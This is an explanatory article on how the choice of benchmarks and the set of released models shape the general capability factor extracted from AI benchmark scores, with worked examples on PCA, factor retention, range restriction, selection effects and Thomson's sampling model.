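# How the choice of benchmarks and the set of released models shape the capability factors extracted from AI test scores

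## How a capability factor is extracted from benchmark scores

People compare AI models mostly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions marked right or wrong, and a leaderboard may list hundreds of models' scores on a dozen benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results in 1904, and the methods that grew out of his work reduce a table of scores to a few underlying variables. When researchers apply these methods to AI models, one variable usually accounts for much more of the variation in scores than the rest. Many researchers call this variable general capability.

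### From scores to a first component

Extracting a capability factor starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The small example below uses invented numbers.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
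| E | 90 | 70 | 70 | 90 |

The four benchmarks together are the battery, and the five models are the model population.

A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 to 1 (perfect agreement). To find the correlation between mathematics and coding, we subtract each column's average from its scores, multiply the two differences for each model, and add the five products, which gives 2,200. Given how spread out the two columns are, the largest possible sum is √(3,000 × 2,000), or about 2,449. Dividing 2,200 by 2,449 gives a correlation of 0.90. We calculate the correlations for the other pairs the same way.

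| | Coding | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Coding | | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge | | | 0.50 |

All six correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold.

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses the table further. It first rescales every benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the four benchmarks have a total variance of 4. It then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights required to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. In this table its weights are 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.43, and its variance is 3.15, or 79% of the total. Most papers call this variance an eigenvalue, because it is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Three more components, each uncorrelated with the ones before it,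 account for the remaining variance, with 0.56, 0.22 and 0.07 respectively.

Each model now has a single number: 2.35 for E, 1.33 for D, −0.54 for C, −1.41 for A and −1.73 for B. The component puts A ahead of B, but this ranking doesn't show that B beats A in mathematics and instruction following and loses to A in the other two.

A benchmark's loading on a component is the correlation between the two. Here the loadings are 0.95 for mathematics, 0.95 for coding, 0.88 for knowledge and 0.76 for instruction following. A general factor is one on which every benchmark in the battery loads positively. Papers on AI often also call a first component a general factor, but the difference between components and factors affects the numbers.

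### Components are not factors

PCA is pure algebra, as Shalizi notes in *Factor Models* (2016). It will return a first component from any table of varying numbers, and it involves no claim about why the scores agree. Factor analysis starts from such a claim. With a single factor, the model is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $g_i$ is the model's unobserved standing on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's loading, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever belongs to that benchmark alone. The $e$ terms are uncorrelated with one another and with $g$. Two benchmarks can then correlate only because both depend on $g$, and their correlation has to equal the product of their loadings.

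The factor model splits each benchmark's variance into common and unique variance. Common variance, or communality, is the part that the factors explain (with one factor, $\lambda_j^2$). Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, divide unique variance into random error and a systematic part specific to the test. For a language model, unique variance might come from an odd output format or the wording of a prompt. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that PCA, read as a factor model, sets all unique variance to zero. The capability estimate then includes the quirks of individual benchmarks.

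The Personality Project's textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* gives an example in which the true loadings are known. Six imaginary tests depend on one factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so their correlations range from 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) down to 0.20 (0.5 × 0.4). Factor analysis of those correlations recovers the six loadings exactly. PCA returns 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50. It understates the highest loading and overstates the other five because it also fits the variance that the tests don't share.

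PCA inflates loadings most when the battery is small. Two tests that correlate at 0.55 have factor loadings of 0.74 but component loadings of 0.88. With twenty such tests, the component loadings fall to 0.76. According to the Personality Project chapter, the inflation is substantial below roughly five to ten tests per component. Some AI analyses are in that range, including *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which runs PCA on a core battery of five benchmarks. When all the communalities are high, however, the tests have little unique variance, and Preacher and MacCallum note that PCA and factor analysis then give similar results.

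### Two kinds of variance share

The most quoted number in this literature is the first-factor share, the proportion of variance assigned to the largest factor or component. It means little unless the reader knows which variance it is a proportion of.

The correlation matrix for the six imaginary tests discussed earlier yields three different percentages. The first component has a variance of 3.14 out of a total of 6, or 52%. The factor's squared loadings add up to 2.71, which is 45% of the total variance. Because 2.71 is also all the variance that the tests have in common, the same factor accounts for 100% of the common variance.

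The size of common variance also depends on how many factors the analyst extracts. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) makes this explicit in a study of 96 model configurations (each a model under one reasoning or effort setting) and twelve benchmarks from the public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of total variance. The three extracted factors have squared loadings that sum to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, respectively, so the first factor accounts for 7.79 out of 10.45, or 74.5% of common variance. The same 7.79 is 65% of the total variance of 12. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, it would have accounted for 100% of common variance by construction.

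*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard and reports a factor that accounts for 75% of the variance. That figure is a share of total variance, while Zhu's 74.5% uses a different denominator, so their closeness is not evidence of replication. Comparing the two analyses would require recomputing both shares with the same denominator and the same number of factors.

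### Choosing the number of factors

Twelve benchmarks yield twelve components, most of which explain little of the variance, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. The Personality Project chapter lists eight procedures for deciding this, and cites the psychologist Henry Kaiser's remark that solutions are easy to make up.

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should account for at least as much variance as a single benchmark does. In the invented table, only the first component passes, with an eigenvalue of 3.15. The rule is popular but has a poor reputation. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that sampling error alone can push an eigenvalue above 1 when there is no further factor to find. Preacher and MacCallum cite studies in which the rule kept too many factors and others in which it kept too few.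 According to the Personality Project, the number of factors it keeps tends to be about a third of the number of variables, whatever the data look like.

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst keeps those before the last big drop. The invented table is an easy case, because the line falls from 3.15 to 0.56 and then flattens. Real data can be harder to read. For a classic set of 24 mental tests, the Personality Project chapter reports a strong argument for one factor and an equally good one for four.

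Parallel analysis replaces the judgement by eye with a comparison against chance:

1. Generate many tables of random numbers, say 100, with as many rows and columns as the real one.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each random table, and note the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on.
3. Keep the real factors, from the largest down, for as long as each one's eigenvalue exceeds the random one of the same rank.

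The comparison matters most when there are few models. In a random table with five rows, two unrelated columns have a squared correlation of 0.25 on average, and with four such columns the largest eigenvalue averages at least 1.75. Kaiser's threshold of 1 is no hurdle at all there. In Zhu's data the first eigenvalue is 9.53 against a random threshold of 1.79, and the second is 0.91 against 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps one factor. (Kaiser's rule and the scree plot agree. The Bayesian information criterion, a measure that trades fit against complexity, prefers four.)

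Studies that compare the rules consistently favour parallel analysis over both Kaiser's rule and the scree plot, according to *Risky Business*, an article on factor analysis of survey data. But as the number of rows grows, the random eigenvalues shrink towards 1 and smaller and smaller factors pass the test, which matters for leaderboards with thousands of rows. Parallel analysis can also retain other factors alongside a dominant one. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors pass parallel analysis.

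### What rotation does

Even after analysts choose the number of factors, the loadings are not unique. With two factors, each benchmark can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates without moving the points, and each of the infinitely many possible rotations fits the correlations equally well. Analysts usually pick one that is easy to interpret, with each benchmark loading highly on one factor and close to zero on the others.

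This choice can make a general factor disappear. The Personality Project chapter shows this with eight body measurements, including height, arm span, weight and chest girth. Before rotation, all eight load positively on the first factor, at between 0.53 and 0.88. This factor is plainly overall size, and it explains 55% of total variance. The second factor contrasts height with width and explains 19%. The chapter then applies varimax, a common rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, and gets one factor for lankiness, which explains 42%, and one for stockiness, which explains 33%. Both solutions explain the same 74% in total, but the rotated one has no separate factor for overall size.

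An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. On the same measurements it also finds a lanky factor and a stocky one, but they correlate at 0.46, and this correlation now reflects overall size. A further factor analysis of the correlated factors can recover size as a factor. Preacher and MacCallum recommend oblique rotation as the safer default because its solution will be close to the uncorrelated one if the factors are unrelated. Zhu objects to using varimax on AI scores in particular because it spreads the shared variance over axes that it forces to be independent, so no single factor can dominate. The choice of rotation may therefore partly explain why an analysis reports several separate skills and no general one.

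### What a dominant factor could mean

Even if all the rules agree and one factor is much larger than the rest, that factor still describes one particular table of scores. In the invented example, dropping the instruction-following benchmark raises the first component's share of total variance from 79% to 89%. Dropping the two strongest models, D and E, instead changes the correlation between mathematics and instruction following from 0.69 to −0.65, which eliminates the positive manifold even though every remaining score is unchanged.

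The dominant factor in real AI data has several possible explanations. A single ability may contribute to performance on every benchmark. Models also differ in things like training compute, and a common cause of that sort can improve many separate skills at once. The factor may also come from the selection of tests and models, if the benchmarks overlap in content or the released models happen to vary in a way that makes all the scores correlate. Several of these may contribute at once, and a factor analysis of a single score matrix cannot by itself distinguish them.

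Kearns doubts that language models even form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and new models quickly replace old ones. Unlike people, models also have known design parameters, such as size, that strongly affect most of their scores.

The answer matters to anyone who relies on a single capability index, which is typically an average of benchmark scores or something close to a first component. Leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise, as Zhu notes. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, ties "systemic risk" to "high impact capabilities", to be evaluated with tools that include benchmarks. An index that tracks a real general ability should help predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested yet. If the index mostly reflects the current choice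 of benchmarks, different benchmarks could reorder the models, and a legal or commercial threshold set on the index would change its meaning whenever the benchmarks changed.

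## What the mathematics implies about the choice of tasks and models

A first component depends only on the correlations between benchmarks, and those correlations depend on which benchmarks and models are in the table. Simple algebra shows how large the effect can be. We can imagine populations where the causes of the scores are known and there are so many models that chance does not affect the results. Any change in the factor must then come from the choice of benchmarks or models.

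### The average correlation sets a minimum share

Take $p$ benchmarks whose pairwise correlations average $\bar r$. The first component's share of total variance cannot be smaller than

$$\frac{1+(p-1)\,\bar r}{p}$$

PCA can choose equal weights of $1/\sqrt{p}$, since their squares add up to 1, so the first component's variance is at least that of the equally weighted sum. The variance of that sum is the total of all the entries in the correlation matrix, divided by $p$. The matrix has $p$ ones on its diagonal and $p(p-1)$ correlations off it, with average $\bar r$, so the first component's variance is at least $1+(p-1)\bar r$.

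In the invented table of five models and four benchmarks, the six correlations average 0.71. The first component's variance must therefore be at least 1 + 3 × 0.71 = 3.13 out of 4, or 78% of the total. The actual figure was 3.15, or 79%. Replacing the mean correlation with the root mean square (the square root of the average squared correlation), which is 0.724 here, gives the maximum, 3.17. Unless the correlations are very uneven, their average almost determines the first component's share.

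Published figures show the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* divides its models into four periods and reports the mean correlation and the first component's share for the same four benchmarks in each. In the first three periods, the mean correlations are 0.72, 0.90 and 0.73, and the reported shares of 79%, 92% and 80% equal the minimum to within rounding. In the last period, the mean correlation is 0.43, and the reported share of 64% exceeds the minimum of 57%.

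The first component's minimum share of total variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. With an average correlation of 0.5, the minimum is 75% for two benchmarks, 60% for five and 54% for twelve. Even when four benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first component accounts for 25% of the variance. Shares from batteries of four and twelve benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

A positive manifold also guarantees that the first component has a positive weight on every benchmark. The variance of a weighted sum is

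$$\sum_j w_j^2+\sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k r_{jk}$$

If some weights are negative, dropping their minus signs leaves the squares unchanged and cannot make any of the products smaller, so the variance stays the same or rises. A weight of zero can't be optimal either, because putting a small positive weight on a benchmark that correlates positively with the rest of the sum would raise the variance.

This is a special case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem in linear algebra. Shalizi's notebook page *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) uses the theorem to show that fitting a factor model always produces a general factor when all the correlations are positive. Krijnen (2004), in *Positive Loadings and Factor Correlations from Positive Covariance Matrices*, proved related results for factor analysis proper. In a one-factor model, positive covariances imply positive loadings. In a hierarchical model, they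 also imply that the lower-level factors correlate positively with one another, which is needed to extract a general factor above them.

If we already know that all the benchmarks correlate positively, we therefore learn nothing more from finding a general factor. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make this point in the title of their comment on animal cognition research, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

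A single factor that describes a large share of the variance isn't much additional evidence either. In his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi drew random positive correlations for five imaginary tests, generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people, and fitted a single factor. Over a thousand repetitions, the factor described 47% of total variance on average. When he limited the correlations to between 0 and 0.5, it still described 29%.

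The positive manifold is still a real finding, because benchmarks could have traded off against one another, as mathematics and instruction following do among the three weakest models in the invented table. A single factor also implies more than positive correlations. Each correlation has to be the product of two loadings, so for any four benchmarks, the three ways of splitting them into pairs must give the same product of correlations. In the invented table, the products are 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, 0.75 × 0.57 = 0.43 and 0.69 × 0.85 = 0.59. With only five models the mismatch means little, but in a large table it would count against a single factor. Passing this check does not settle what causes the correlations, since a model such as Godfrey Thomson's, in which each test samples from many independent abilities, can also pass it.

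### The mix of benchmarks can hide a factor

Suppose benchmarks come in two kinds, reasoning and factual recall. Two benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and two of different kinds correlate at 0.3. The set of models is fixed, and the analyst chooses which eight benchmarks to include.

With four reasoning tests and four recall tests, the first component weights all eight equally. Its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.6. The second component contrasts reasoning with recall, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The other six eigenvalues are 0.2 each, for a total of 8. Two eigenvalues exceed 1, so Kaiser's rule keeps two factors.

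Now take seven reasoning benchmarks and one recall benchmark. The seven behave alike, so they can be combined into one sum, scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1. This sum has a variance of 1 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.8 and a covariance of $0.3\sqrt{7}$ with the recall benchmark. The two eigenvalues of interest are then those of a small matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5.8 & 0.3\sqrt7\\ 0.3\sqrt7 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda = 3.4\pm\sqrt{2.4^2+0.63}$$

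They come to 5.93 and 0.87. Kaiser's rule now keeps one factor.

A benchmark's loading is its weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. *On the Correlation between Random Variables and their Principal Components* (2023) proves that these loadings equal the correlations between the benchmarks and the component. Each reasoning benchmark has a weight of 0.373 and the recall benchmark has 0.159, so multiplying by √5.93, or 2.43, gives loadings of 0.91 and 0.39. Some papers report the weights themselves as loadings. For example, the "loadings" of 0.44 to 0.46 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* are weights, and the corresponding loadings are about 0.93 to 0.98.

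The mixes in between show how the recall factor shrinks:

| Reasoning + recall benchmarks | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | First share of total variance | Loading of reasoning | Loading of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 4.60 | 2.20 | 57.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 + 3 | 4.81 | 1.99 | 60% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 6 + 2 | 5.31 | 1.49 | 66% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 7 + 1 | 5.93 | 0.87 | 74% | 0.91 | 0.39 |

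Kaiser's rule discards every component whose eigenvalue is below 1, which is always the average eigenvalue of a correlation matrix, as *A dichotomous behavior of Guttman-Kaiser criterion from equi-correlated normal population* (2022) notes. A single recall benchmark adds a variance of exactly 1 to the battery, but the first component absorbs some of it, leaving less than 1. Under this rule, an ability therefore needs at least two benchmarks to appear as its own factor.

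Parallel analysis can be stricter still. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* shuffled the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue was 1.48. This threshold rises with the number of benchmarks, so with 19 models, even the battery with two recall benchmarks, whose second eigenvalue is 1.49, would appear to have only one factor.

An analyst who sees loadings of 0.91 and 0.39 may well decide that recall is a poor measure of general capability and drop it, which raises the first component's share from 74% to 83%. With one reasoning benchmark and seven for recall, the loadings would have been reversed, and reasoning would have looked like the poor measure. Shalizi describes the same temptation in *g, a Statistical Myth*. In his first random example, removing the test with the lowest loading raised the factor's share of total variance from 56% to 68%,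 although no real factor had produced the scores.

The mix of benchmarks can also reverse a ranking. A reasoning specialist might score one standard deviation above average on every reasoning benchmark and one below on every recall benchmark, while a recall specialist has the opposite profile. In the battery with seven reasoning benchmarks, the reasoning specialist scores about one standard deviation above average on the first component, and the recall specialist about one below. With four benchmarks of each kind they tie, and with seven recall benchmarks the recall specialist ranks higher.

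A factor model that allows for two correlated abilities is less sensitive to the mix of benchmarks. The correlation between the reasoning and recall factors is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, whether the battery has two benchmarks of each kind or twenty of one and two of the other. This correlation measures how much the two abilities have in common much better than the first component's share of the variance does.

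### A wider range of models makes the factor larger

Now fix the benchmarks and vary the models. Suppose each score is the sum of a common cause $c$, the same for all benchmarks, and noise with a variance of 1 that is independent for each benchmark. If $c$ has variance $V$ across the model population, any two benchmarks have a covariance of $V$ and each has a variance of $V+1$. They therefore correlate at

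$$r=\frac{V}{V+1}$$

All the correlations are equal, so the minimum share from the earlier formula is now exact. For eight benchmarks:

| Variance of the common cause | Correlation between benchmarks | First eigenvalue | First component's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 82.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 30% |

The common cause could be training compute. Suppose scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, and the benchmarks are scaled so that $V$ is 4. The variance of an even spread is proportional to the square of its width, so $V$ falls to 1 if the analyst keeps only the models within two orders of magnitude, and to 0.25 within a single order. The benchmarks and the effect of compute on scores are the same in all three rows of the table.

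Statisticians call this range restriction. Because of it, a study of large models from one year and a study of everything from the smallest open model to the largest commercial one can report very different shares without contradicting each other. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) summarises work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that measured agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are compared. A small share is therefore weak evidence against a general ability when the models are similar, and a large share is weak evidence for one when they vary widely.

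Range restriction can even make the factor fail a retention rule. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the largest eigenvalue has to exceed 2.91 to pass parallel analysis with nine models and six benchmarks. The threshold would be higher for eight benchmarks, so an eigenvalue of 2.4 would not pass with so few models.

The correlation depends only on the ratio of $V$ to the noise variance, so unreliable benchmarks lower it just as testing similar models does. Doubling the noise variance in the widest population reduces the correlation from 0.8 to 0.67.

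### Pooling two generations can create a factor

A common cause can vary in discrete steps. Suppose a table contains equal numbers of old-generation and new-generation models. Within each generation, the benchmarks are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, so a model's coding score does not help predict its mathematics score. The new generation averages four standard deviations higher on every benchmark.

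The covariance between two benchmarks in a pooled table is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance between the groups' means. Here the covariance within each generation is 0. The two generations' means lie 2 below and 2 above the overall average, so the covariance between means is $2^2=4$. Each benchmark has a pooled variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so any two benchmarks correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. With eight benchmarks, the first component accounts for 82.5% of the total variance in the pooled table, but within either generation it would account for 12.5%, the minimum possible for eight benchmarks.

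If half the models are new, a gap of $d$ standard deviations between the group means contributes $d^2/4$, which has the same role as $V$ in the previous example. A gap of one standard deviation gives a correlation of 0.2, and a gap of two gives 0.5. For a given gap, the correlation is highest when the two groups are the same size. If only a tenth of the models are new, a gap of four standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.59.

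Pooling can also hide a trade-off. If two benchmarks correlate at −0.5 within each generation, they still correlate at (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7 in the pooled table. Progress between generations would then make the two skills appear to go together, even though developers who improved one tended to lose some of the other.

In an example from Ruscio (2015), *Taxometrics*, voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity are uncorrelated among women and among men. Women score higher on both, so the two traits correlate in a mixed group, and the correlation is strongest when the group has equal numbers of men and women.

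In *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, Meredith (1993) analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When he pooled the sexes, three factors fitted the data poorly (p = 0.020) and a fourth improved the fit (p = 0.109). He called the fourth factor essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences. When he measured each person against the average for their own sex, three factors were enough by the usual threshold (p = 0.076). An analyst who knows which generation each AI model belongs to can make the same adjustment by subtracting each generation's mean before calculating the correlations.

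Without such labels, a factor analysis of the correlations cannot distinguish a single smooth ability from two separate generations of AI models. *Factor Models in Statistics* points out that for every $q$-factor model there is a mixture of $q+1$ distinct clusters with exactly the same means and covariances.

The full distribution of scores does contain more information. With a gap of four standard deviations, a histogram of the scores would have two humps. For smaller gaps, Ruscio describes a procedure called MAXCOV, which needs three variables:

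1. Sort the cases by one variable and divide them into slices, such as tenths.
2. Within each slice, calculate the covariance between the other two variables.
3. Plot the covariances in order. If there are two groups, the slices at either end contain mostly one group and have a covariance near 0, while a slice with an even mix produces a peak. A continuous trait gives no distinct peak.

This would need hundreds of models. Ruscio also warns that skewed variables can produce much the same curve as a small high-scoring group, and benchmark scores that bunch near 0% or 100% are often skewed.

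### Selection on release can hide a factor

Developers don't release every model they train. Suppose two abilities are independent and normally distributed across all trained models, and developers release only the models for which the sum of the two is above average. A released model that is weak in one ability must then be strong in the other, since it would otherwise have stayed private. As a result, the two abilities correlate at about −0.47 among released models.

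To check this number, call the abilities $X$ and $Y$, each with a variance of 1. Their sum and their difference are independent, and each has a variance of 2. Keeping the upper half of the sums reduces the variance of the sum to a fraction $v = 1-2/\pi$, or 0.363, of its original value. The variance of the difference stays the same. From these two variances,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\frac{2v-2}{4}=-0.318,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X)=\frac{2v+2}{4}=0.682$$

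and the correlation is −0.318/0.682 = −0.467. Statisticians know this effect as Berkson's paradox. Stricter selection makes it stronger: if companies release only the top tenth, the correlation is −0.71.

The same selection weakens real correlations. Two abilities that correlate at 0.8 among all trained models correlate at 0.53 among the released half, and a true correlation of 0.47 falls to zero. A table of released models can therefore understate how closely abilities are related, whereas pooling generations can overstate it.

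*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that pits models against each other, then released the best one. If many companies each trained 27 unrelated variants and published only the one with the highest sum of two independent abilities, those abilities would correlate at about −0.6 across the published models.

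Variants from one company have a lot in common, however, so choosing among them changes little. If nine tenths of the variance in each ability lies between companies and one tenth between a company's own variants, the correlation is only −0.04. Outsiders can't tell which case applies. Yang and Chen stress that neither the number of hidden variants nor their similarity is public. Even in a family they could examine, the correlation between the chance errors in the variants' scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, depending on the calculation.

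The effect also depends on how many abilities enter the release decision and on the rule used. If a company releases only models whose total across eight independent abilities is above average, each pair of abilities correlates at only −0.09 among the released models, because a model can make up for one weakness with any of the seven other abilities. If the company instead requires each ability to meet its own threshold, regardless of the others, independent abilities stay uncorrelated. Selecting on a headline average, or on the one or two benchmarks the company most wants to win, would distort a factor analysis more.

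### What stays the same under selection

Correlations and standardised loadings change with the model population, but unstandardised loadings can stay fixed. An unstandardised loading is the number of points by which a score rises when the factor rises by one unit. In the example of the common cause $c$ with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, this loading is 1 for every score at all three variances.

Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, showed that this holds generally. If a factor model is true of a parent population, there is a set of unstandardised loadings that fits every subpopulation obtained by selection, provided that the selection does not act directly on the observed scores and does not eliminate the variation in any factor. In matrix form, the covariances in the parent population and in a selected group are

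$$\Sigma=\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top}+\Psi,\qquad \Sigma_s=\Lambda\Phi_s\Lambda^{\top}+\Psi_s$$

Here $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, $\Phi$ the variances and covariances of the factors, and $\Psi$ the unique variances of the benchmarks. The subscript $s$ marks the terms that may change in the selected group. The loadings do not change, so $\Lambda$ has no subscript.

Suppose one unit of a factor adds 10 points in mathematics, 8 in coding and 5 in knowledge, and each benchmark has a unique variance of 100. The factor's variance is 4 among all models and 1 in a narrower group.

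| | All models | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| Unstandardised loadings (mathematics, coding, knowledge) | 10, 8, 5 | 10, 8, 5 |
| Standardised loadings, same order | 0.89, 0.85, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.62, 0.45 |
| Covariance of mathematics and coding | 320 | 80 |
| Covariance of mathematics and knowledge | 200 | 50 |
| Covariance of coding and knowledge | 160 | 40 |

An analyst who knew only the covariances could still find the ratio of the loadings. Mathematics' covariance with knowledge divided by coding's is 200/160 among all models and 50/40 in the narrower group. Both equal 1.25, the ratio of mathematics' loading (10) to coding's (8).

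Standardising the scores separately in each group hides this agreement. The standardised loadings all fall, but by different proportions, so the first component also rotates, by about 2 degrees in this example. A small rotation can therefore occur without any change in how the benchmarks depend on the factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses rotations of this kind to argue that the factor has changed as new models arrived.

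The result holds only under strict conditions, which Meredith set out in full in 1993. Within every group of models that share the same value of the variable governing selection, such as release year, the benchmarks' unique parts must average zero and be uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. Selection by release year violates the first condition if, for example, developers in later years added training data that raised only coding scores.

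Selecting models by their benchmark scores always violates the conditions of Meredith's theorem. The theorem requires the selection variable to be uncorrelated with the benchmarks' unique parts, which Meredith notes rules out any function of the observed scores. Each score includes the benchmark's unique part, so a cutoff on scores favours models that happened to do well on that part. Loadings may therefore change when companies decide whether to release a model by looking at the same benchmarks that researchers later analyse, or when a researcher keeps only the top of a leaderboard.

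Where the conditions are plausible, they offer a test, usually carried out with confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst splits the models into groups, fits a factor model with separate loadings in each group, and fits it again with the loadings forced to be equal. If the second version fits much worse, the loadings differ. Newsom (2025), in *Factorial Invariance Example*, applies this to five questions about positive feelings, answered by widowed and non-widowed people. Two groups and five questions supply 30 variances and covariances. The version with separate loadings estimates 20 parameters, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom, and making the loadings equal saves another four. (It removes five loadings, but the second group's factor variance then has to be estimated.)

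A stronger version also examines the averages. If the factor accounts for all the differences between groups, a group that is one unit higher on it should score 10 points higher in mathematics, 8 in coding and 5 in knowledge. Suppose newer models instead score 10, 20 and 5 points higher. Coding has then gained 12 points that the factor doesn't explain, even if the loadings are identical. Meredith found something similar in his twelve cognitive tests. A model with the same loadings for men and women fitted well only if he let some tests have sex differences that the common factors didn't explain. When he required the common factors to account for every difference between men and women, the fit became poor (p = 0.002).

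Researchers have begun to apply such tests to AI. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, proposes comparing loadings between language models and people before interpreting a model's test score as if it were a person's. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) treats families of models as groups of examinees and checks whether individual questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, function differently across families.

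A test can fail because there is no single factor with fixed effects, or because the selection violated Meredith's conditions. It can also fail because a benchmark is near its maximum score. Scores on such a benchmark rise less as models improve, so its loading will be lower among strong models even if one ability determines performance on every benchmark. A test may pass only because there is too little data, since with a few dozen models only large differences in loadings are detectable.

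Even a convincing pass would not show whether the factor is an ability or only a common cause such as training compute, because the equations don't specify what the factor is. Suppose that compute improves mathematics, coding and knowledge through three unrelated mechanisms, and that the scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 10, 8 and 5 points per unit respectively. The loadings would be the same in every range of compute, and the average scores would shift in proportion to them. The models would therefore pass both versions of the test without having any ability that contributes to all three benchmarks.

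The two explanations differ in what should happen when a developer improves one skill directly. If mathematics and coding draw on a shared ability, mathematics training that strengthens this ability should also raise coding scores. If they only share a compute budget, extra mathematics training within the same budget may not help coding. A table of scores from finished models doesn't compare coding scores with and without the extra mathematics training.

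## Explanations of a general factor and the evidence from human testing

Spearman attributed the positive correlations among people's test scores, known as the positive manifold, to a single ability that every test draws on to some degree. Later theorists found several ways the same correlations could arise without such an ability. Researchers have also measured how far a general factor depends on the choice of tests by giving the same people several independently designed test batteries.

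### One ability or many small ones

Spearman's theory corresponds to the one-factor model, and he thought of the factor as a kind of mental energy. Others have since proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size as the explanation. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) agree that these play a major role in intelligence but note that psychologists don't generally accept any of them as the single cause.

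Spearman's main evidence was that the correlation between two tests was close to the product of their loadings, as a single factor requires. He believed that only a general factor could produce this pattern.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce scores that appeared to have a general factor. He imitated one pupil's results on ten tests by throwing 145 dice and adding up a different subset for each test. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test only, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Two tests that used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common would correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw the dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to tell his correlations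 from those of a true general factor.

Thomson had chosen carefully which dice the tests would share, and he acknowledged that the arrangement wasn't random. His later theory dropped the special arrangement. Suppose the mind contains $N$ independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, each varying from person to person with a variance of 1. One test uses each element with probability $p$, another with probability $q$, and a score is the sum of the elements used. The scores then have variances of about $pN$ and $qN$. Their covariance is the number of elements they have in common, which is about $pqN$, so

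$$r=\frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN\cdot qN}}=\sqrt{pq}$$

If twelve tests each use a random 70% of the elements, every pair correlates at about 0.7. The first component then accounts for about 72% of the total variance (1 + 11 × 0.7 = 8.7 out of 12), even though the model contains no single ability. With 1,000 elements, of which each test uses exactly 700, the correlations typically differ from 0.7 by only about 0.01. If each test used 30% of the elements instead, the first component would account for about 36% of the variance.

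The correlation $\sqrt{pq}$ is what two tests would have if their loadings on a single factor were $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$. These are also the tests' correlations with the total of all $N$ elements. A general factor in Thomson's model therefore measures the total strength of a person's elements, and two people can have the same total with quite different strengths in individual elements.

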